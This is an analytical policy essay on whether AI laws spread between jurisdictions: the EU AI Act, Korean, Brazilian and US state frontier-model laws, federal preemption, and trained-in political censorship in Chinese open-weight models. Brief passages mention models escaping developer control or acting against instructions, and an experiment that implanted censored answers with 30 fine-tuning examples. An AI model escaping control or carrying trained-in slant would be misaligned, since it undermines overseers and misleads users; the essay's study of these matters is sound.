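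South Korea did not copy most of the EU's compliance checks. CEPA notes that third-party certification is voluntary and that officials mostly act after a system is on the market. Fines are capped at ₩30 million (about €21,000), which is negligible for a large developer. The EU can fine companies up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices.

The Korean safety duties for large models apply to those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10<sup>26</sup>, so Korean officials may have copied the threshold from the US.

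The Korean government chose to emphasise guidance over penalties in the first year of its AI Basic Act (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS, a cloud company that benefits from light rules, praised this approach as a reference case for other regulators. *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (이데일리, 2026) reports that companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI after six months. In November a lawyer told a meeting in Seoul that it remained unclear who had which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

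Vietnam's law, passed in December 2025, is closer to the EU's in structure than South Korea's is. It sorts AI systems into three risk levels and requires checks on high-risk systems before use. It leaves many details to government decrees, which largely determine how strict it is. Japan's law is the furthest from the EU's. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate and advise them but can't fine them under this law. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that people sometimes describe even the Japanese and Korean laws as influenced by the EU, but the text of Japan's law offers little support for this.

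Brazil has the clearest link to the EU's law. Siegmann and Anderljung report that a lawmaker in charge of an earlier AI bill called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for changes to it. The current bill has risk classes similar to the EU's and, in Almada's view, tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. Industry has already weakened some of its high-risk provisions, according to CEPA. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the report on the bill was unfinished and the house needed to talk to the Senate (Lins 2026, in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Later that month a committee approved a separate bill on AI and consumer rights, with human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor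 de IA* (2026).

Canada has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, lapsed when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, instead requires chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce harmful content and have procedures for users at risk of suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). This looks more like an online safety law than the AI Act. The government may still be strict, as the minister has promised a powerful regulator (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026).

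Lawyers described Colorado's 2024 AI law as influenced by the EU, according to Almada. It required companies that used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the AI's impact. Lawmakers postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law keeps notices and human review but drops the compulsory impact assessments.

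### Problems with the Act as a model

Almada and Radu worry about what would happen if governments did copy the Act. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to, and protecting fundamental rights is not enough by itself. It does have a general power to harmonise rules for its single market, so the Commission built the AI Act on product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a product meets technical requirements before selling it.

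Product safety law treats risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. An engineer can estimate both for a lift that might fall, but estimating them for an insult to someone's dignity is much harder. The method can also miss harm that builds up from many acts that are each barely harmful. Because the Act states its requirements in abstract terms, developers and private standards bodies have to decide what they mean in practice. The standards bodies work in technical language and rarely admit the public, so Almada and Radu doubt that they should settle questions about rights.

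Other countries mostly don't share the EU's legal limits, so they could protect rights directly. But a government with few AI experts might borrow the Act's text, along with its weaknesses. It might also lack the courts, privacy law and discrimination law that cover some of the Act's gaps in Europe. Almada and Radu think the Act's weaknesses are more likely to spread through companies than through copied laws. Customers abroad may assume that a product certified under EU rules protects their rights, and developers may neglect whatever the certificate doesn't cover.

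The laws passed since then don't fit the fear that other governments would copy the AI Act wholesale very well. Brazil's senators added rights to the EU's model, and South Korea dropped most of the product safety procedures. Vietnam's law is a better test because it requires checks before use, but it has been in force for less than a year. It is also too early to tell whether companies will spread the EU's high-risk rules to other countries, because those rules do not apply yet.

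### Learning from one another's experiments

Crum expects governments to learn from one another instead of copying one leader. The idea comes from experimentalist governance, a theory in which independent governments share broad goals but don't know which measures work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows selectively.

Crum thinks the AI Act is hard to copy whole because so much of it consists of procedures. Other governments could easily adopt its clear rules, such as the bans and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but the Act leaves most of the detail to later standards and codes. It also regulates in two ways, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and the Commission supervising general-purpose models. Crum takes this as a sign that the EU is keeping its options open.

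The EU's behaviour supports part of this account. In 2026 it added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, after the United States and Britain had already passed laws against such images. But the theory is hard to prove wrong, because Crum allows that learning may lead governments towards the same rules or leave them with different ones, so almost any pattern of laws would fit. It would be better evidence if a government changed its law after studying how another country's worked. South Korea may become such a case, since it is already applying rules that the EU has postponed.

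### Few imitators so far

CEPA found that the Act had inspired few similar laws elsewhere. It named Peru, which had two AI laws along EU lines but weak oversight, and listed only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, though the Canadian bill had already lapsed. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan had all chosen lighter approaches. CEPA says the Act has had little influence because it is complicated, came before international talks had produced common ground, and makes companies pay for checks before they sell anything. Many governments also expect AI to do more good than harm, whereas they broadly agreed on the need to protect privacy.

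This count may have come too early. Vietnam has since passed its law, and Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, names Chile as another country whose lawmakers have followed the Act to a significant extent. The EU's 1995 privacy directive also took a long time to spread. A study cited by Siegmann and Anderljung found that, in 2012, 19 of 33 privacy laws outside Europe had at least seven of ten features distinctive to the directive. A count of near-complete copies also misses partial borrowing, such as South Korea's duties for high-impact uses. CEPA itself thinks that a scandal, such as a death caused by a self-driving car, could lead governments to look for a ready-made law.

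The comparison with privacy law has limits, though, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the EU's rules on data transfers. It is also hard to tell whether a country that adopts only parts of the Act's approach took them from the EU. For example, the Act includes the OECD's definition of an AI system, so another country that uses similar words may have taken them from the OECD.

### How the EU delayed its own rules

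In the summer of 2025 the Commission resisted calls to pause the Act, but in November it proposed a delay. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed in mid-2026. The Act's main duties will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

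One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Without the rest, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act's abstract requirements meant.

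The EU also simplified some duties for smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*) and banned AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time. Raposo thinks the EU missed a chance to reduce the burden on high-risk systems. In 2025, the Commission had already dropped a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI.

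American pressure probably helped those who wanted a delay, but it doesn't explain well which rules the EU delayed. The duties for general-purpose models affect the large American developers most directly, and the EU began enforcing them on schedule in August 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, which lacked standards and which many European companies also wanted to delay.

### Did the delay or US pressure change plans elsewhere?

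There is little sign that the EU's delay made other governments stop. Vietnam passed its law three weeks after the Commission proposed the delay, and South Korea's took effect the following month. Before the proposal, the Korean government had already announced its plan to hold back fines. In November 2026 South Korea's national AI committee decided to revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee was choosing how to legislate, not retreating from the Act. Motta also postponed the Brazilian vote for domestic reasons.

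Governments considering an AI law know that US trade pressure has changed other digital rules. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In November 2025 South Korea promised the United States that its digital rules, including those for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies.

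The evidence that such pressure changed a general AI law is much weaker. South Korea passed its lenient law, and Canada's bill lapsed, before Trump took office in January 2025. Canada's later choices may be a better example of American influence. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued in 2025 that regulating alone was hard while the United States and China were unwilling to accept constraints. But Canada could have had this worry about competition without any threat of tariffs.

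The pressure on Colorado came from within the United States. A presidential order of December 2025 singled out the state's AI law for criticism and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the law already faced local opposition, which might have been enough to defeat it on its own. The governor had signed it with reservations in 2024, and lawmakers had first postponed it in August 2025.

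## California's and New York's laws on frontier models

Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. California's law on frontier models, however, has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed close copies. California's car emission rules, which gave the California effect its name, also spread to other states, but a federal law controlled how those states could adopt them.

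### Car emissions

The federal Clean Air Act forbids every state except California to set its own exhaust standards for new cars. California had regulated exhaust before the federal government did, so Congress let it keep setting stricter standards as long as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver each time. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specific faults, such as that California has no "compelling and extraordinary conditions" that call for separate standards. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly. A state may not force carmakers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and the Californian one.

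For years carmakers built two versions, one for California and a cheaper "49-state car" for everyone else. In the 1990s northeastern states began adopting California's standards. Each state that joined left fewer buyers for the cheaper version, so carmakers would lose less profit by dropping it (*L* in the earlier cost comparison), while the cost of keeping two versions (*D*) stayed much the same. The carmakers and the northeastern states agreed on a voluntary national programme, and from the 2001 model year the companies sold cars close to California's standard across the country. By the early 2020s about 17 states had adopted at least some of California's rules. Together with California, they accounted for roughly 40% of new car sales.

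Carmakers split in 2019 when the first Trump administration withdrew California's permission to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut their cars' emissions nationwide, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the administration in court. General Motors changed sides within weeks of the 2020 election. These companies faced the same market and similar engineering costs, so their guesses about future federal policy probably mattered too.

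California's later rule on electric cars was easier to confine to California and the states that had copied it. It required a rising share of each company's new cars in the state to be zero-emission, reaching 100% in 2035. A carmaker could comply by sending more electric cars to those states while still selling petrol cars elsewhere.

In June 2025 President Trump signed three congressional resolutions cancelling the waivers for this rule and for two rules on trucks. The carmakers' main trade association had lobbied for the cancellation. Congress used a fast procedure meant for federal regulations, although its audit office and the Senate's parliamentarian had advised that it didn't apply to waivers. California and ten other states sued the same day. The resolutions left older waivers in place, but they bar the EPA from approving substantially the same rules unless Congress passes a new law.

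AI has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act. California needed no waiver to regulate frontier models, and other states can adopt altered versions of its law, so developers could face more than two sets of rules. But California also has no guaranteed exception if Congress preempts state AI laws.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, calls the new law much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

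California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it manages models that it uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute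 in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The company may change its framework, but it must publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

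SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports and monthly updates on the company's response.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3% of annual revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

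Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and California can fine it for not following them. A company that promises less is therefore less likely to be fined. The law doesn't set a required level of safety or forbid anyone to train or release a model. But it clearly covers internal use, which may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill as passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers promised to amend it, and the final version became law in March 2026. The final version borrows California's language for the framework and the release reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New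 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York almost certainly copied California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's legislative findings nearly word for word, along with its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics for the framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called California's law a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

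Illinois passed the third such law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the law follows California's and New York's and is part of a push for a national framework led by states.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
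| Heavier duties for | models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, revenue above $500 million | same | same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |
| Registration of owners | no | every two years | every year |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

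New York mostly loosened its law to match California's, whereas the California effect is supposed to make rules stricter. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. California's milder law gave developers and the governor a ready alternative to the bill the legislature had passed. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, however, and gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further reporting rules.

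By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the final vote, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and the act's other rules, and may read unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

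Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states' laws, also lists the anonymous reporting channel as an Illinois addition, but SB 53 already requires one. The audit is the main new duty. If developers comply, people everywhere, including California and Brazil, will be able to read the results, because each company has only one framework to audit.

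### What developers published

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

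Anthropic describes the framework as covering its frontier models in general, not only those offered in California. SB 53 gives it little choice, because the framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models wherever people use them. A company could in theory write a laxer framework for models it keeps out of California, but it would save almost nothing and would have to explain to customers in Texas why they get less protection.

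One document can also serve several laws. Anthropic says its framework is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", but doesn't name them. New York and Illinois ask for the same ten topics, so a developer can probably reuse the text and add only the separate filings. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also need a safety framework, but they can keep most of it confidential, whereas California makes them publish it.

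Much of the content of these frameworks predates the law. Anthropic says its framework largely reflects practices it has followed for years, and California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only criticism, but now it also risks a fine and may not make misleading statements about its compliance.

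Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Two months earlier, Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic dropped this promise openly, but SB 53's penalties didn't apply to it because they cover only the document the law requires. Keeping two documents lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking fines over the extra promises, but it also makes the most ambitious promises the easiest to withdraw.

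In an early dispute about enforcement, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its instructions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Although the law is Californian, any missing safeguards would have been missing for users everywhere.

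Outsiders can't see most of what SB 53 added to the earlier voluntary policies. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish combined, anonymous figures on incidents. Until then, it is hard to tell whether developers have changed how they work or only what they publish.

### California's market or California's companies

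Davis Wright Tremaine says the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard". This is mostly right for the few developers above the thresholds. They publish one framework for all their models, and they can meet most of the three laws' requirements with the same work.

However, the standard is national only in a limited sense. It requires companies to disclose and follow a safety policy, but one company's policy may be much weaker than another's. It also doesn't directly bind the thousands of companies that use AI without training frontier models. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobbying group Engine, argues that these laws still affect small companies that build on the largest models. That could happen if developers raised prices or tightened their terms, but three laws that mostly require documents seem unlikely to cause much of either.

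The source of California's influence is less clear. Developers might follow SB 53 because they want Californian customers, which is why carmakers followed the state's rules. Few of the country's cars are built in California, but more than a tenth are sold there, so the state's influence over carmakers came almost entirely from its market. Or developers might follow SB 53 because they are based in California, in which case the state is regulating local companies whose products are used worldwide. Only the first explanation would make this a California effect in the usual sense.

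Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California and sell there, so either fact could explain their behaviour. Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington state, but both have large operations in California and had already promised several governments in 2024 that they would publish safety frameworks. The best test would be a developer with neither an office in California nor an earlier promise. If DeepSeek trained a model above SB 53's threshold and published a framework that met the law's requirements, that would be good evidence that access to the Californian market matters.

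New York will provide another test from January 2027, because none of these developers has its headquarters there. But the final RAISE Act adds so little to SB 53's requirements that compliance will reveal only a little about the influence of New York's market. The original version, with its ban and larger fines, would have been more informative. New York's decision to drop it suggests that lawmakers weren't confident enough to impose much stricter terms on their own, even with a very large state market, though Hochul may simply have preferred a milder law.

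The two explanations also reinforce each other, because California's market gives companies less reason to leave, and having them nearby makes the law easier to enforce. Facebook took users outside Europe beyond the GDPR's reach by changing which of its companies served them. An AI developer would gain much less by moving from San Francisco to Austin, because California could still apply SB 53 to a company that offers its models to Californians.

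Vogel's account of exporters who want their own government to match a foreign rule also fits what Anthropic did. The company endorsed SB 53, and when it published its compliance framework, it called for a federal law with similar duties. But Anthropic had supported a federal framework before SB 53 passed, so complying with California's law doesn't explain why it first took that position.

### Attempts to override the states

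Congress can override, or *preempt*, state AI laws, but its first attempts to do so failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported another Republican attempt that autumn, which also failed.

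President Trump then ordered federal agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order set up a group of government lawyers to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

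An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The president needs either a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or an agency that Congress has authorized to override state rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed each federal attempt since the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. EPIC is right about the order alone, but its claim about agencies is less certain because courts would have to decide how much power existing statutes give them.

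In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft targets laws on AI development. SB 53 and its copies would be among the most obvious candidates to be overridden.

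The proposal also led to a separate bill, introduced in July, that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). These duties resemble those in Illinois. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require reporting and outside audits for advanced AI, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of late November, Congress had still not overridden the state laws.

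If Congress passed both the override and the new duties, California's rule would spread to the whole country, but California would lose control of it. This partly happened with car standards, as the federal government repeatedly tightened its own rules after California had shown what carmakers could do. If Congress passed only the override, developers could drop their frameworks, and researchers could judge how much the state laws had mattered by how many developers kept them.

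The states prepared for a federal law in different ways. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York may also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state rule. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's. The provisions on equivalent federal rules and substitutes matter only if Congress leaves the state laws in force.

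### How far one state may reach

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this also limits how each state can affect trade beyond its borders, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The most relevant decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. Producers argued that they could not easily track which cuts would end up in California, so the law would force them to change farms that mostly supplied other states. Their constitutional complaint rested on what Bradford calls non-divisibility. The Supreme Court rejected it because a state law does not violate the Constitution merely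 by having large effects elsewhere, and producers could separate their supplies or stop selling in California.

States therefore have considerable freedom to set conditions on how products sold in their markets are made, but less freedom to regulate transactions that have no link to the state. In 1982, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that could have blocked takeovers of companies with no shareholders in Illinois.

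SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models developed or offered in California. This makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are based there, and probably little to a Texas developer with customers in California. A developer with neither staff nor users in California would have a much better case against the law. New York avoided this problem by limiting the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The limit narrows the law only a little, because almost any popular model will have users in New York, and the developer's duties then cover risks from that model wherever it was trained.

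The First Amendment could be a bigger obstacle, because it restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. xAI raised a free speech argument when it sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. California can argue that SB 53 concerns product safety, where courts more readily allow the government to compel disclosure of facts. But most of SB 53's requirements are to write or publish something, so a broad ruling against compelled disclosure would weaken it more than a ruling on its territorial reach.

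## China's content rules inside models used abroad

Developers may be following California's law because so many of them are based there. China's rules on political content reach people abroad for a similar reason. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu publish open-weight models, and people worldwide download them along with any restrictions the models learned in training.

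### What the Chinese measures require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content through filters and retraining. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Companies completed this registration for 238 services in 2024. The regulator's staff also check how models answer politically sensitive questions.

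A national standard with more detailed safety requirements took effect in November 2025, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Under an earlier version, from 2024, companies had to test their models on two sets of at least 500 questions each. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set but no more than 5% of the second. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a company couldn't comply by having its model refuse everything about Chinese politics.

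Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. A Chinese company that ran a chatbot only for Brazilians would have no duties under the Measures, although other Chinese laws would still apply. Any restrictions that Brazilians encounter in a Chinese model therefore go beyond what the Measures require.

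### Filters on the company's own service

A company can follow these rules by adding a filter to the service it hosts or by training the model to avoid certain content. People who download the model get the effects of that training but not the filter.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) shows that a service's filter can block questions the model itself would answer. The researchers put nearly 3,000 questions about companies' annual reports to each model. Moonshot's own service for its model Kimi K2.6 rejected 20 of them as "high risk", but the same model answered all 20 through another company's service. Eight of the rejected questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes Xi Jinping. Another six concerned Nintendo and were apparently rejected by mistake.

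*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which describes a guessing game for language models, reports similar trouble with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu's service always rejected requests containing 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, and Moonshot's usually did. The paper traces Moonshot's rejections to three paragraphs, about Taiwanese warships, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. The paragraph about the activist also triggered Zhipu's filter, but the reason may have been its mention of prostitution.

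Both studies used ordinary English text. Moonshot and Zhipu could easily have switched off such filters for foreign customers, but had not done so on the connections the researchers used.

### Restrictions learned in training

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1, which censors its answers even when people run it on their own computers. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, leaving out any that three American models had flagged as harmful. In 97% of cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement by saying that Taiwan had always been part of China.

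The researchers picked questions that R1 censored, so this collection can't show how often R1 censors questions. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the test had 190 open-ended questions. The rates for DeepSeek V3.1 in the table come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.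 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a later CAISI test of another Moonshot model on a larger set of questions. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each.

| Test | What the researchers counted | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues, R1's censored questions in translation | stock answers and refusals | R1: 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean, 61.2% in Farsi | – |
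| CAISI, 190 questions | agreement with misleading party narratives | DeepSeek V3.1: 12% in Chinese, 5% in English | 2–3% |
| CAISI, larger set | agreement with party talking points | Kimi K2 Thinking: about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | – |
| Pan and Xu, 145 questions | refusals | 10–60% in Chinese | 0–2.8% in Chinese |

The rows measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared. CAISI's fourfold difference is an average over three models, and for V3.1 in English the gap is only about twofold. The US government also had an interest in the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the academic tests found restrictions too, and CAISI itself called Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English. That model's answers contain much less party language in English, Spanish or Arabic than in Chinese.

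Refusal rates alone can also mislead. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested nine small open-weight models with 16 pointed questions in Chinese, including some about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of the questions. Two models from its successor family, Qwen3.5, refused none, but their answers received the worst possible score for party slant. The scores are rough because an AI model assigned them, but the same model rated answers about comparable Western events as neutral. Slanted answers would also be consistent with the 2024 limit on refusals.

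DeepSeek trained its smaller models on answers from R1. Naseh and colleagues found R1's kind of censorship in at most 0.3% of these models' answers to the English questions. Frank had people review one of these models in Chinese, and they classed 78% of its answers as propaganda. The two studies used different languages and different definitions of censorship.

### Whether the rules caused the restrictions

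Chinese models might avoid these subjects even without the Measures, because their training data comes partly from an internet that the government has censored for decades. Pan and Xu found smaller differences between languages than between Chinese and American models, so the language of the training data is unlikely to explain everything. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive political questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before the Measures took effect, refused 10% of the questions in Chinese, against 32–60% for the other three Chinese models. But ChatGLM was developed at a university, which may also explain its lower rate, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown causation.

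In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ruled out another explanation, that Chinese models are simply more cautious. They gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research similarly found that censors of Chinese social media focused on posts that could bring people together. Open-weight models showed the same gap between China and other settings, although the experiments could not show whether training or filters caused it.

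The law produces different results at different companies. Among the models Frank tested, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers to 88% of the human-reviewed Chinese-language questions, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda on 94%. Chinese companies released both models in 2024. Developers evidently either have some choice in how they follow the rules or follow them with different success.

### Why companies publish one version

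DeepSeek could have made a less restricted R1 for foreign users without repeating all of the training. V3, the general model it developed R1 from, censored only 13% of the questions that Naseh and colleagues collected. They chose those questions because R1 censored them, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two models, but it suggests that much of the restriction came late in training.

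The same researchers also showed that adding a restriction takes little training. They trained a small model on 1,000 examples plus 30 examples of censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its maths and science scores hardly fell. It also began to censor some other subjects.

A second version would therefore add only the modest cost of another round of fine-tuning, more testing and separate updates (*D* in the earlier cost comparison). But the profit lost abroad by publishing the restricted version (*L*) is probably even smaller. Most people who download these models want help with programming, documents or research, and rarely ask about Tiananmen. In the finance study, only 18 of 23,736 attempts to get an answer from Chinese models still ended in a refusal after the researchers had used the other route for Kimi.

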